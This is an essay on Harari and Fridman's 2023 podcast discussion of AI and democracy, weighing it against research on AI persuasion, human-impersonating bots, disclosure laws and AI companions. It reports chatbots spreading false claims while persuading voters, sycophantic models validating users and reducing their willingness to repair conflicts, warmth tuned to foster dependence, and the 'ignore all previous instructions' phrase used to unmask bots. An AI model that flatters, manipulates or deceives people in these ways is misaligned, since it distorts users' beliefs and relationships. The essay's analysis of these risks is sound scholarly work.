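# Yuval Noah Harari and Lex Fridman on AI, Language and Democracy (2023)

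## What did Harari and Fridman discuss in July 2023?

Yuval Noah Harari is an Israeli historian and philosopher who lectures at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. He is best known for *Sapiens*, a history of the human species for general readers, and later books such as *Homo Deus* are about how technology may affect that species. Lex Fridman is an AI researcher who hosts a podcast of very long interviews. In the show's listing, *Lex Fridman Podcast*, he gives his affiliation as "MIT and beyond" and says his subjects include science, the nature of intelligence, love and power.

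On 17 July 2023 Fridman released a conversation with Harari as episode 390, which runs for about 2 hours and 44 minutes. Four months earlier OpenAI had released GPT-4, a large language model, which is an AI system trained on vast amounts of text to produce and respond to language. Harari told Fridman that he had been writing about AI for some eight years and that it had still arrived faster and in a more powerful form than he expected. He was most struck that these systems could produce whole, coherent texts with a logic and a structure, though he had heard people dismiss them as stitching together words from here and there. AI imitations of his own writing contained ideas he would never put forward, but he thought the prose was astonishingly good.

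AI is not the main subject of the episode, though. Of the fourteen chapters listed on the page for Lex Fridman Podcast *#390*, only "Intelligence" and "AI safety" are mainly about AI. The others cover subjects including Hitler, the war in Ukraine, conspiracy theories, meditation, love and death, with a long discussion of the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, whom Fridman had interviewed a few days before. AI takes up roughly three quarters of an hour: most of the first twenty minutes, about seven minutes from 0:32, five from 1:40, and the stretch from 1:59 to 2:14. Harari's warnings depend on a theory of history that he sets out mostly outside those passages, between 0:20 and 0:30, when the talk is about Neanderthals and chimpanzees.

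### Stories and money

In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yuval Noah Harari*, Harari says that if he were alone on an island with a chimpanzee, an elephant and a pig, he would not bet on himself as the best survivor. He attributes human success to cooperation. Chimpanzees cooperate in groups of fifty or a hundred, and so, as far as archaeologists can tell, did Neanderthals. About 70,000 years ago, *Homo sapiens* began to cooperate in practically unlimited numbers, and today's trade network joins eight billion people, nearly all of them strangers to one another. Harari's explanation is that they believe the same stories, by which he means shared fictions such as gods, nations and companies. Strangers can work together because enough of them believe in the same fiction.

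Harari's main example is money. Nobody can eat or drink a dollar bill, and most dollars are now just information passing between computers. A shopkeeper accepts a dollar for a banana because she expects the next person to accept it from her, and bankers and finance ministers maintain that expectation by telling everyone what a dollar is worth. Fridman asked at what point a useful fiction becomes accepted reality. Harari answered that it does when enough people believe it. He pointed to cryptocurrencies, where a coin is worth nothing if only one person believes in it but can be worth tens of thousands of dollars if a great many people do.

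A dollar arguably has more than belief behind it, since the US government accepts dollars for taxes and has courts and police. Harari could partly answer this, because he counts countries as stories too. But a story backed by institutions is much harder to dislodge than a rumour, which matters if the worry is that machines will soon produce millions of new stories.

Harari calls stories tools, which are good when people use them to reduce suffering. He also thinks people can be honest about having invented them. Everyone knows that human beings invented the rules of football, so human beings can change them. The US Constitution opens with "We the People" and includes a procedure for amending it, which Americans later used to abolish slavery. The Ten Commandments, whose text names God as the author, have no such procedure. Harari wants much the same honesty about who is speaking when he asks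 that an AI system make clear that it is an AI.

Harari connects stories to AI through language. Large-scale cooperation needs shared stories, people make and pass on stories in language, and a machine that commands language can therefore make its own. This much is hard to fault, but the further claim that such a machine could take control of whatever holds a society together is much less secure, partly because of Harari's own account of history. At 0:46 he says that nobody can explain why Christianity beat its many rivals in the Roman Empire, and that if history were replayed a hundred times, Christianity might win twice. If luck matters that much in deciding which stories spread, then skill at composing them does not give anyone, human or machine, reliable control over what people believe. It may still give an advantage, perhaps a large one with enough attempts.

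### Intelligence without feeling

In the first minutes of the talk, Harari distinguishes intelligence from consciousness, which he thinks the technology industry tends to confuse. He defines intelligence as the ability to solve problems and attain goals, such as winning at chess, driving a car or diagnosing a disease, and consciousness as the ability to feel things such as pain, pleasure, love and hate. He says people mix them up because the two go together in humans and other animals, which solve problems by having feelings. A computer that wins at chess, however, does not feel happy about it. Plants, another of his examples, attain goals in sophisticated ways and, as far as anyone knows, feel nothing. He thinks consciousness with no intelligence at all is probably impossible.

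Fridman was less sure than Harari that intelligence and consciousness can be separated so clearly. He asked whether they might have to occur together everywhere, and later suggested that the larger language models of 2023 might already be conscious. Harari highly doubted it, but he did not rule out a conscious machine in the future, because nobody knows whether consciousness depends on the carbon chemistry that all known life shares.

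Harari also doesn't think anyone can prove that another being is conscious. People have direct access only to their own feelings and credit others with consciousness by social convention. Pet owners are certain their dogs are conscious because they have a relationship with them, yet they buy bacon without thinking about the pig, which Harari says is far more intelligent than a dog. He expects people to start treating computers as conscious as they form attachments to them, and he thinks the legal system is close to doing the same, whether or not computers feel anything.

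Harari also uses this distinction to decide what deserves protection. He says the hero of a story is real if it can suffer. When a nation loses a war, its soldiers, civilians and horses suffer, but the nation itself does not. By this test, an AI that feels nothing has no moral claim on anyone, however intelligent it is, but an AI that could suffer would need rights.

Harari says the letters AI ought to stand for "alien intelligence" because it solves problems and attains goals in a very different way from humans, not because it came from outer space ("it came from Silicon Valley"). The label fits how these systems work better than it fits the material they learn from. Language models learn from human writing, and Harari himself says at 2:07 that present AI is mostly digesting the products of human culture.

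Harari is not quite consistent about whether AI understands people. At 2:05 he describes the danger as an intelligence that people do not understand "but it understands us". Two minutes later he says the danger of handing AI the sphere of ideas is that "it doesn't understand us". He probably means two kinds of understanding, since a system can learn which words move people without grasping what is good for them, much as an advertiser can. But he never says so, and it is unclear which of the two he fears.

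### Where the "hacking" claim comes from

The phrase most closely tied to Harari's view of AI, that it has hacked the operating system of civilization, comes from two essays he published in spring 2023. Harari compares language to an operating system, the software on which a computer's other programs run, because laws, religions, money and politics all exist in language.

Harari, Harris and Raskin (2023) used the metaphor in *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*, published in the New York Times on 24 March, ten days after the release of GPT-4. Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin founded the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that wants technology to serve people's interests. The three wrote that AI has learned to command language and so "can now hack and manipulate the operating system of civilization". They called social media humanity's first contact with AI and said that humanity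 lost, although the AI behind the news feeds only selected what people saw and wrote none of it. They called large language models the second contact. They asked world leaders to buy time. Mollman (2023), in the Fortune article *A.I. is 'seizing the master key of civilization'*, pointed out that they proposed no particular regulation.

Five weeks later Harari, writing alone, went further. Econlib's *Harari and the Danger of Artificial Intelligence* dates his essay in The Economist to 28 April. In the reprint, *AI has hacked the operating system of human civilization*, he switched to the past tense, writing that AI can generate language and has "thereby" hacked the system. This time he proposed safety checks before release, modelled on US drug approval, and a rule that AI must disclose that it is AI.

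The two essays offer little evidence that the hacking has already happened, so the March wording, "can hack", is easier to defend than the past tense. Harari's example of a person under a language model's influence is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who said in June 2022 that the company's chatbot LaMDA had become sentient, and who lost his job over it. Harari thinks the claim was probably false and finds it more telling that a man would risk a lucrative career for a chatbot. That is a reasonable point, but it rests on one engineer. The other cases, social media feeds and the QAnon conspiracy movement, involve messages that people wrote and machines spread.

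The phrase comes up once in the podcast, at 0:33, with a narrower meaning. Fridman had been describing how easily a programmer could make a machine plead not to be hurt or switched off. "It basically hacks our operating system", Harari replied, and uses some of our best qualities against us. He meant that machines that feign suffering exploit our compassion, rather than language in general. The episode is therefore the wrong source for the claim about civilization, although Harari does discuss the larger idea without using the phrase. From 2:03 he goes through Plato's prisoners, who take shadows on a cave wall for reality, and Descartes' deceiving demon, as he had in both essays, and warns of people living among illusions made by an alien intelligence.

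Harari's proposals are fairly moderate. He told Fridman that AI has "tremendous positive potential" in medicine, healthcare and education, and that he was not advocating a ban on it. He was less concerned with how people develop AI than with how they release it into the public sphere. He did ask for bans on particular uses, chiefly AI that poses as a human being and AI built to fake feelings. He would be glad to see machines take over the supermarket checkout, provided the cashiers get better work. He also suggested spending a dollar on developing the human mind for every dollar spent on AI. The essays are gloomier because, as he explains in his essay for The Economist, the people who develop AI already talk enough about its benefits, and the job of historians and philosophers is to point out the dangers.

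### How far Fridman is a techno-optimist

Techno-optimism is the view that new technology will on the whole improve human life and that fear should not hold it back. Fridman fits the first part of this definition better than the second. In the conversation, he often takes a more hopeful view than Harari. Harari sees AI as a machine for manipulating people, while Fridman imagines a friend with encyclopedic knowledge who calmly sets out every side of a controversy. He also wonders whether people and machines might form worthwhile bonds. But he immediately adds that these are early days and that people could bias such systems.

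At 1:41, Harari worried that armies, corporations and politicians would use AI and bioengineering to make humans more intelligent and disciplined but less compassionate. Fridman thought a "brave new world" was more likely, in which people chase short-term pleasure, no longer think or create, and are easy for a central power to control. He thought humans were pretty good as they are, flaws included. At 2:10, Fridman responded to the problem of AI text that convinces readers while getting its facts wrong by calling it "both scary and beautiful" that human brains love language so much. Harari agreed and said this had been the secret of politics and religion for thousands of years.

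The two perhaps agreed most at 1:36, when they were not discussing AI. Fridman said he saw an underlying optimism in Harari's work, a belief that history is more than a struggle for power because people can change their stories by talking. Harari offered feminism as proof, a movement that overturned a system thousands of years old without starting a war. He also said he admired Fridman for interviewing difficult leaders in the hope of changing their views even slightly. Harari's fear of AI, like this hope, comes from the idea that talk can change what people believe, because a machine that talks well can change it too.

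Fridman's later episodes show much the same mixture of hope and worry. In June 2024 he interviewed Roman Yampolskiy, a safety researcher who puts the chance that advanced AI will eventually destroy civilization at almost 100 percent. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, Fridman says he is excited for the future and believes it will be a good one, though not "with blinders on". He brings up the pleasure society again, and says he worries more about AI getting people to do things than about AI acting in the physical world. Harari and colleagues made a very similar point in the New York Times essay, where they wrote that AI could make humans pull the trigger by telling them the right story.

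In June 2025, Fridman asked Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, about "p(doom)", the probability that AI which matches and then surpasses human experts will destroy human civilization. Fridman says in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sundar Pichai* that his own estimate is "about 10%", which is too high for a techno-optimist in any ordinary sense. Pichai gave no figure. He called the underlying risk pretty high, but trusted humanity to pull together if the threat grew. Harari, Harris and Raskin had opened their essay with the same 10 percent figure. They reported that half the AI researchers in a 2022 survey put the chance of human extinction, or something comparably bad, at 10 percent or more, and asked who would board a plane on those odds.

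Fridman draws a different lesson from it. He told Pichai that people should also ask how likely doom is without AI, since AI might make humanity smarter and kinder and save it from other threats. This is a sensible comparison to ask for. If civilization had a 15 percent chance of destroying itself without AI, Fridman's estimate of 10 percent with AI would favor building it. If the chance without AI were 2 percent, the same estimate would favor stopping. Fridman gave no figure for the world without AI, so his estimate doesn't show whether building it is safer.

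By early 2026, Fridman was discussing the future on the assumption that AI would probably transform the world. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for State of AI in 2026*, a discussion with two machine learning researchers, he asks about life a hundred years from now and describes that time as "presumably post-singularity". The singularity is the point at which AI advances beyond human ability to foresee or follow it.

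## Can AI that passes for human ruin democratic debate?

In the Lex Fridman Podcast transcript (0:34 to 0:39), Harari argues for banning AI that poses as human. He calls democracy basically a conversation between people. Society collapses without trust, he says, and people who can't tell whom they are talking to will stop trusting one another. Millions or even billions of AI agents could soon enter the public sphere. They never sleep or eat, and they can get to know each listener and tailor what they say to that person's life story. If they flood the public sphere, he argues, the conversation between people fails and so does democracy, though he thinks other types of regime could survive. He doesn't explain why, but presumably a dictatorship has less need for its citizens to persuade one another.

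In the New York Times essay, Harari and colleagues had argued more loosely that democracy becomes untenable once AI has hacked language. The podcast version is better because bots could plausibly damage trust. Harari's essay for The Economist, quoted by Econlib, adds another reason: spending time trying to change a bot's declared opinions is pointless, while the bot can keep refining its messages until they work. A voter who mistakes a bot for a person and argues with it all evening has wasted the evening, even if it never changes her mind.

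### Fake humans and fake money

Harari's main example is retweets. He is interested in a post that 500 people retweet but not in one that 500 bots retweet, and the retweet count is the same for both. If users learn that half of all retweets come from bots but can't tell which half, a post with 500 retweets might have 500 people behind it or none. A sensible reader then discounts every retweet count, including those that came entirely from people. Honest users lose a way to show what matters to them, even if the bots fool nobody. Bots don't need command of language to retweet, and Harari says such bots are already at work, so this part of his worry depends least on forecasts.

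Harari proposes a ban: "The same way we ban fake money, we should ban fake humans." It would cover invented people as well as deepfakes of real ones, but would allow AI teachers and doctors as long as people know they are dealing with an AI. Harari argues that bots have no freedom of expression, so banning them doesn't restrict free expression. It is easy to accept that a system that feels nothing has no such freedom, but his conclusion doesn't follow, because a bot usually posts on behalf of a person who does. A charity that runs an automated account for flood warnings would lose something if the state shut the account down, but very little if it only had to label it, which is mostly what Harari is asking for.

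The philosopher Daniel Dennett made the same comparison with money in The Atlantic in May 2023, a few weeks after Harari's essay in The Economist. In the passages quoted in Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI*, he called "counterfeit people" the most dangerous artifacts in human history and wanted the law to forbid both making them and passing them on. He had firmer ideas than Harari about enforcement, proposing a watermark like the one that protects most of the world's banknotes, with phones and computers built to warn users of fakes. Anyone who disabled the watermark would face "horrific penalties", and companies would be liable for any misuse of their products. He expected enormous damage to trust even if people learned to spot the fakes. Three years later, the AI critic Gary Marcus renewed the call in *We URGENTLY need a federal law forbidding AI from impersonating humans*, noting that almost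 anyone's appearance can now be faked on video at almost no cost.

Eric Schliesser, a philosopher who commented on a draft of Dennett's essay, doubts that fake money is a good comparison. Schliesser (2023), in *Counterfeit digital persons*, argues that counterfeiting mainly hurt rulers, who needed control of the currency to collect taxes and pay their debts. Forged money sometimes helped trade when gold and silver coins were scarce, and the death penalty for forgery disappeared as power passed to parliaments in the nineteenth century. He also rejects Dennett's premise that democracy depends on the informed consent of the governed. He says real democracies rely on parties, newspapers, interest groups and bureaucracies to make up for what voters don't know.

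Harari's premise is a little different, since people can hold a conversation without being well informed. But the point about institutions counts against him too. Much of the democratic conversation takes place in parliaments, party meetings and newspapers, where people generally know who is speaking, so bots would damage the open internet long before they ruined the whole conversation. Schliesser still wants laws against the deception, but he fears that governments will go too far and build a surveillance society to keep the fakes out. That seems a real drawback of any strict ban, because a platform that must exclude fake humans has to check who is human, and some people have good reasons to speak anonymously.

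### Fridman's two replies

Fridman first replied to this argument at 0:14, before Harari had made it, by describing his calm, encyclopedic AI adviser. He wanted it to cover conspiracy theories too, including what their supporters offer as evidence.

Some evidence supports him. For *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) built an AI assistant that suggested messages to people in divisive political conversations online. In a randomized trial, when one person had the assistant, the other reported a better conversation, and both became more willing to let political opponents express their views. Neither side changed its policy positions. AI can evidently improve political conversations between people, at least when it openly helps one of them and doesn't replace anyone.

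Chatbots can also talk people out of false beliefs. Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, describes a study by David Rand, Gordon Pennycook and colleagues in which arguments from chatbots reduced belief in conspiracy theories. The arguments worked even when participants thought they were talking to a human expert, which suggests that the arguments persuaded people and that they weren't simply deferring to a machine. This is good news for Fridman's adviser, but a false argument may work in the same way. *Countering AI-Generated Misinformation With Pre-Emptive Source Discreditation and Debunking* reports two experiments, with 1,223 people in total, in which a misleading article written by AI influenced people's reasoning whether the researchers attributed it to a human or to an AI.

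Fridman's second reply, at 0:36, was that "fake human" might be a spectrum, and that AI systems might take offence at the term or start to identify as human. Harari had just said that people turn fictions into realities by believing in them, so Fridman suggested that someone's feelings for an AI might be real. He wondered whether people would then still be allowed to unplug the AI or remove its voice from social media. Harari replied that he was not trying to silence AI, and that it can have a voice "as an AI" as long as listeners know what it is.

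This deals with the case Fridman raised, since a person's feelings can be real whatever they are directed at, and a label doesn't forbid them. Messages that a person and a machine produce together are a harder problem for Harari. People who used the assistant built by Argyle and colleagues could accept, change or ignore each suggestion. If someone accepts one unchanged, is the message human? Harari comes close to a test when he says that an AI's retweet is not "a human being making a conscious decision". By that standard the accepted message is human, because somebody chose to send it. But a campaign worker who approves a thousand AI-written posts in an afternoon also makes a thousand choices of a sort, so lawmakers would have to decide how much thought is enough.

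### Attention and persuasion

The flood of AI-generated text that Harari fears may also find few readers. Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argue in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023) that demand limits how much misinformation people consume, and that supply hardly matters. False stories are already plentiful and free, yet the average internet user sees very few of them. A small, very active group consumes most of them, and its members tend to be strong partisans or to distrust institutions. Generative AI can produce more text for them, but it can't give anyone more time to read it. The researchers estimate that AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times more than that of reliable news to tip the balance toward misinformation.

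That is a convincing answer to the fear of endless fake articles, but less so to the fear of bots that make a post look popular, since these compete for the attention people already have. It hardly addresses Harari's talking agents. In a footnote, the three set aside the possibility of chatbots that pose as human, befriend people and then feed them misinformation, because it was entirely speculative at the time.

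Two large studies published in December 2025 give a better idea of what conversational AI can do. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in Science, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) recruited 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale before and after discussing it with one of 19 language models, which had been told which position to argue for. Across the conditions tested, the conversations moved participants an average of 9.4 points toward that position, compared with a control group that had no such conversation. Among people who had disagreed at the start, the average was 15.2 points. Harari was right to worry more about machines that converse than about machines that only write, since a conversation with GPT-4o was 41 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same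 model. Over a third of the conversation's effect remained a month later.

Harari seems to have been wrong about tailoring, or at least early. In their British study, Hackenburg and colleagues found that giving the models information about each participant added only 0.43 points to their persuasive effect on average, and no method of personalizing added more than one point. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found that customized messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. (They found no clear gain from interaction either, but the British study, with nearly 77,000 people, is probably the better guide on that.) Neither result rules out Harari's scenario, in which an AI knows someone's life story. The fullest profile in the British study contained the participant's opinion on the issue, the reasons for it and nine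 facts such as age and party, much less than a friend would know.

The model was most persuasive when it supplied many facts. Hackenburg and colleagues tried eight prompts, based on techniques such as storytelling and moral appeals. The model moved opinions most, by 10.6 points, when prompted to focus on facts and evidence, compared with 8.3 points when prompted only to be as persuasive as possible. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points.

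Many of the models' claims were false. The researchers checked 466,769 claims, mostly with another AI system whose ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81 percent were accurate, but the methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. For the newer of two versions of GPT-4o, 62 percent of claims were accurate under the facts-and-evidence prompt, compared with 78 percent under other prompts. The researchers estimated that a model combining all the most effective methods would move people by 15.9 points, or 26.5 points if they had disagreed at first, and that nearly 30 percent of its claims would be inaccurate.

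Lying does not seem to make chatbots more persuasive, though. When the team told one model to make information up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Rand, who worked on both December studies, told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that a bot required to keep supplying facts eventually runs out of good ones. A campaign could therefore misinform many voters without asking its bot to lie. It also wouldn't need a leading AI company's help. Hackenburg and colleagues took a small, freely available model and used a second model to pick the most persuasive of at least twelve candidate replies at every turn. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to about 9, roughly the same as a version of GPT-4o.

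The other study, which Hause Lin and colleagues published in Nature, tested chatbots on voters during real elections. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), 2,306 US citizens chatted before the 2024 presidential election with a bot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Vargiu and Nai's *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (2025) puts the effect at about 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, roughly a third of which remained after a month. Waldron, writing for Cornell University, reports a shift of 3.9 points among likely Trump voters and 1.5 among likely Harris voters, but Science News reports the larger shift among Harris voters. The conversations seldom changed how the Americans planned to vote. In Canada and Poland, with 1,530 and 2,118 participants, bots moved opposing voters by around 10 points.

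The study is also relevant to Fridman's adviser. In all three countries, bots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than bots arguing for left-leaning ones, although the researchers had told every bot to stick to facts. These bots were advocates, so a neutral adviser might be more accurate. But whoever sets up the adviser could make it partisan, a risk Fridman acknowledged.

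It is hard to say how much of this would carry over to a real campaign. The participants were study volunteers, paid in the British case, who talked politics with a machine for nine minutes on average. Hackenburg and colleagues say perhaps the most important limit on AI persuasion is the difficulty of getting people to have such conversations voluntarily. If a conversation moves an opposing voter by 10 points, but only one such voter in a hundred has one, the average shift among opposing voters is a tenth of a point.

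### The forecasts for 2024 and 2028

In The Economist, Harari asked readers to imagine what mass-produced political content, fake news and scriptures for new cults would do to the 2024 American presidential race. His New York Times essay said the 2028 race "might no longer be run by humans".

AI played a part in the 2024 campaign from early on. In April 2023 the Republican National Committee answered President Biden's reelection bid with a 32-second video of imagined disasters, including a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. Popular Science's *Why AI could be a big problem for the 2024 presidential election* notes that the video carried a small disclaimer that its imagery was entirely AI-generated. This is roughly the kind of label Harari wants, but the ad was still designed to frighten people.

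The elections held around 2024 did not bring a flood of AI-generated content. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, collected studies from many of the countries that voted. In India, fewer than two dozen of 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages contained AI-generated content. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute confirmed 16 viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes in the British general election, and 11 in the French and European elections combined. About 6 percent of the American election misinformation that the News Literacy Project tracked involved AI, and Meta reported that AI accounted for less than 1 percent of the fact-checked misinformation on its platforms. Ordinary tricks, such as real pictures with false captions, were far more common. Two days before Slovakia's 2023 election, a fake recording spread that seemed to show a candidate discussing electoral fraud. Even this,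 the best-known suspected case, had no clear effect on the result.

These figures count only items recognized as AI-made, mostly posts, images and recordings. Nearly all of them would miss a bot that passed for an ordinary voter in a comment thread. Simon and Altay reply that if AI had swayed voters on a mass scale, it would have left traces in the polls. They think the evidence rules out strong effects in 2024 but not subtle ones, which seems right. Harari's warning about 2024 therefore looks exaggerated, although he asked people to imagine an impact without saying how large it would be. The 2028 sentence is harder to judge, partly because the election is two years away and partly because the essay doesn't describe what a race no longer run by humans would look like. If candidates use AI to write their speeches and choose their targets, humans are arguably still running the race.

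### Would disclosure work?

People can't be relied on to spot fake humans. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran a version of the test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950. Judges exchanged text messages with a person and an AI system simultaneously for five minutes, then decided which was the person. The study used 126 undergraduates and 158 online workers, who played 1,023 games. Judges picked GPT-4.5 over the real person 73 percent of the time when it was told to act as an introverted young person who uses slang and knows internet culture. Without that persona, the figure fell to 36 percent. The judges were not just guessing, since they picked ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, only 23 percent of the time.

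Most judges relied on small talk, which the models handled well. Saying something bizarre, or telling the witness to ignore all previous instructions, worked better, but few people would try that on a stranger in a political discussion. Judges who knew about language models or often used chatbots were not reliably more accurate. Since voters can't detect the bots, the people who build and run them have to disclose them. GPT-4.5 passed reliably only when somebody had given it a human character to play (73 percent of the time, against 36 percent without one), which suggests that a law should aim at whoever assigns the character.

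But a label would not stop an AI from persuading people. According to Waldron, every participant in both December 2025 studies was told they were talking to an AI, and the bots still shifted their opinions. *Countering AI-Generated Misinformation With Pre-Emptive Source Discreditation and Debunking* found that an advance warning made people trust AI-generated information less in general but did not significantly reduce the influence of a misleading article. A disclaimer had no effect either. Correcting the false content afterwards reduced the article's influence, but only the correction and advance warning together eliminated it.

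Harari's rule therefore addresses some of his fears much better than others. It would fix the retweet count, where all that matters is whether the 500 are people, and it would keep voters from arguing with machines they mistake for neighbors. But it would do little about an openly labelled chatbot that makes 22 claims in a conversation, several of them false. Vargiu and Nai also want AI systems to disclose that they are AI, but they would add transparency about what developers train the models to do and limits on political outreach, which address persuasion more directly.

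Lawmakers have adopted parts of the rule. A California law that took effect in July 2019 made it unlawful to use a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. Operators who disclose the bot are not liable. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act is broader because it requires no intent to deceive. Providers must design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The Act, adopted in 2024, set this duty to apply from 2 August 2026. The European rule may still not cover Harari's 500 retweeting bots, since a bot that only passes on posts arguably doesn't interact directly with anyone.

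## Do AI companions help people or exploit them?

An AI companion is a chatbot designed or used for friendship, romance or emotional support. People who choose to confide in one generally know it is an AI, so a label does even less for them. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,028 British adults before a trial and found that a third had turned to AI for company or emotional support in the past year, and four percent did so daily. Most used general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT rather than apps sold as companions.

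### From attention to intimacy

Harari told Fridman (0:10 to 0:14) that people had spent ten years building machines to grab attention on social media and were now building machines to grab intimacy, which he thought much more dangerous. He argued that people listen badly because their own feelings distract them. They are waiting to speak, or are too irritated to notice what the other person feels. A computer has no feelings, he said, so it can give its user its full attention. Almost everybody craves that kind of attention, and a machine that supplies it will seem to have an empathic mind. Harari called machines with superhuman skill at this "psychological and social weapons of mass destruction".

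Harari's argument leaves out the owner's motive. A machine with no feelings can still serve its owner's interests, and if the owner earns more from longer conversations, the machine isn't quite as selfless a listener as Harari makes it sound. Taking the owner into account makes his fear more plausible, but also suggests that companions with different owners might behave differently.

Fridman objected that people don't respect someone who only listens. He said a friend has to have moods and be "an asshole sometimes", and might walk away at any moment. Harari agreed. Fridman then asked whether one could optimize for this. Harari replied that if psychologists found "17% inattention" to be good for a conversation, programmers could supply exactly that much, or the AI could find the ideal figure by trial and error.

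Kirk and colleagues later tried something similar, varying warmth instead of inattention. They used a steering vector, a direction in a model's internal representations that researchers can add in larger or smaller amounts to change its behavior. Theirs controlled how much the model acted like someone seeking friendship, with humor, simulated emotion and claims of personal experience. On a scale from −1 (cold and formal) to +1 (warmest), attachment peaked at about +0.5, and people liked the warmest version less. The median model released in 2025 scored 0.28, and models had been getting warmer each year. A company can evidently find the level of warmth that people like best, but it can't use this method to create the friend Fridman described, who might really leave.

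Fridman hoped (0:14) that the same algorithms would become personal assistants that help people grow. He may also be right that feelings for an AI can be real, but whether the bond is good for the person is a separate question that researchers can test.

### Relief and dependence

The most encouraging results are short-term. De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, measured how lonely people felt before and after talking to an AI companion. The conversation helped about as much as talking to another person and more than watching YouTube videos. In a separate experiment, the benefit lasted through a week of use. People underestimated how much better they would feel. Feeling heard explained the relief better than the chatbot's conversational skill, which fits both Harari's account of the temptation of AI companions and Fridman's hope that they might do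 some good.

A chatbot looks less effective over two weeks. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a study of 296 first-semester university students who were randomly assigned to text a fellow student, chat with a supportive AI "friend" or write one sentence in a journal every day. The fellow student was also chosen at random. Only the students who texted a person ended up less lonely, by around nine percent according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. The chatbot did no better than the journal. Both findings could easily be true, since someone can feel better after every chat and still be just as lonely after two weeks. Texting a fellow student can also lead to spending time together in person.

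Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned people to talk to warmer or colder versions of the same model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the first session, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points. The warm versions made people sadder when conversations ended, an effect that grew over the month, and more inclined to seek AI companionship in the future. They had no detectable effect on depression, anxiety, loneliness or general wellbeing.

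About 23 percent of the participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, which the researchers treat as a signal of dependence. They estimate that for every 23 people given a warm model instead of a cold one, one more will show this pattern. If the people with the warm model also talk about their emotions, and those with the cold one talk about politics, the estimate rises to one more in every 11. The people who discussed personal matters finished the month in slightly worse emotional health than those who debated British policy. The researchers think they probably missed out on a benefit rather than being directly harmed.

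Heavy users seem to do worse, but it is hard to say why. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned whether people typed or spoke, and what they talked about. Those who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended up lonelier, socialized less and depended on it more, even after the researchers adjusted for how they had started. But participants chose how much to use it, so becoming lonelier during the month may have led people to chat longer. Voice seemed better than text at first, but the advantage faded with heavy use. Loneliness fell slightly on average, but every group used a chatbot, so something else, such as the time of year, could have been the cause.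 The average participant also spent little more than five minutes a day on it, which is very little time for a close relationship.

In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 people who had chosen to use Character.AI, an app where people talk to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who had kept up an intense relationship with the chatbots reported lower wellbeing, mainly because they spent less time with others in person. The associations were small. The researchers measured chatbot use and in-person contact in the same follow-up survey, so people may have turned to Character.AI because they had nobody to see.

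One trial counts against calling companions addictive. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people either to chat with Replika, a popular companion app, or to play word games. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the trial involved 183 people and ran for 21 days, and four weeks afterwards the word games had proved more habit-forming than Replika. An average can hide a minority who get hooked, as the 23 percent in the British trial suggest, but most people who try a companion probably won't get hooked.

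### Flattery

Fridman's claim that a companion needs some friction is true in one sense, but it doesn't seem to describe what most people choose. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people talked to three unlabelled chatbots: one that agreed with them, one that stayed neutral and one that challenged them. When asked which they would most want to keep talking to, 54.6 percent chose the one that agreed. They tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Those who preferred the one that challenged them were more likely to praise its objective advice, so people can tell the chatbots apart.

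The same team assigned 1,364 Americans to one of these styles, or to no AI, for three weeks of conversations about personal problems. Compared with the neutral chatbot, the flattering one left people slightly less satisfied with their real social lives (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they didn't see less of other people. Users of the neutral chatbot felt clearly better understood by people than by the AI, while users of the flattering one felt almost equally understood by both. The effect is small, but close to what Harari feared, and it occurred even though the chatbot remembered nothing from one conversation to the next.

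Flattery can also damage a particular friendship. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 11 leading models on 2,000 Reddit posts in which other users had judged that the poster behaved badly. In 51 percent of cases, the models told the poster otherwise. The researchers then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who talked to a flattering chatbot felt 25 percent more in the right than those who talked to a franker one, and were 10 percent less willing to apologize or otherwise repair things. They also rated its answers as better and trusted it more. If companies train models on that kind of approval, they will get more flattery, even if nobody intends it.

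### Feigned suffering

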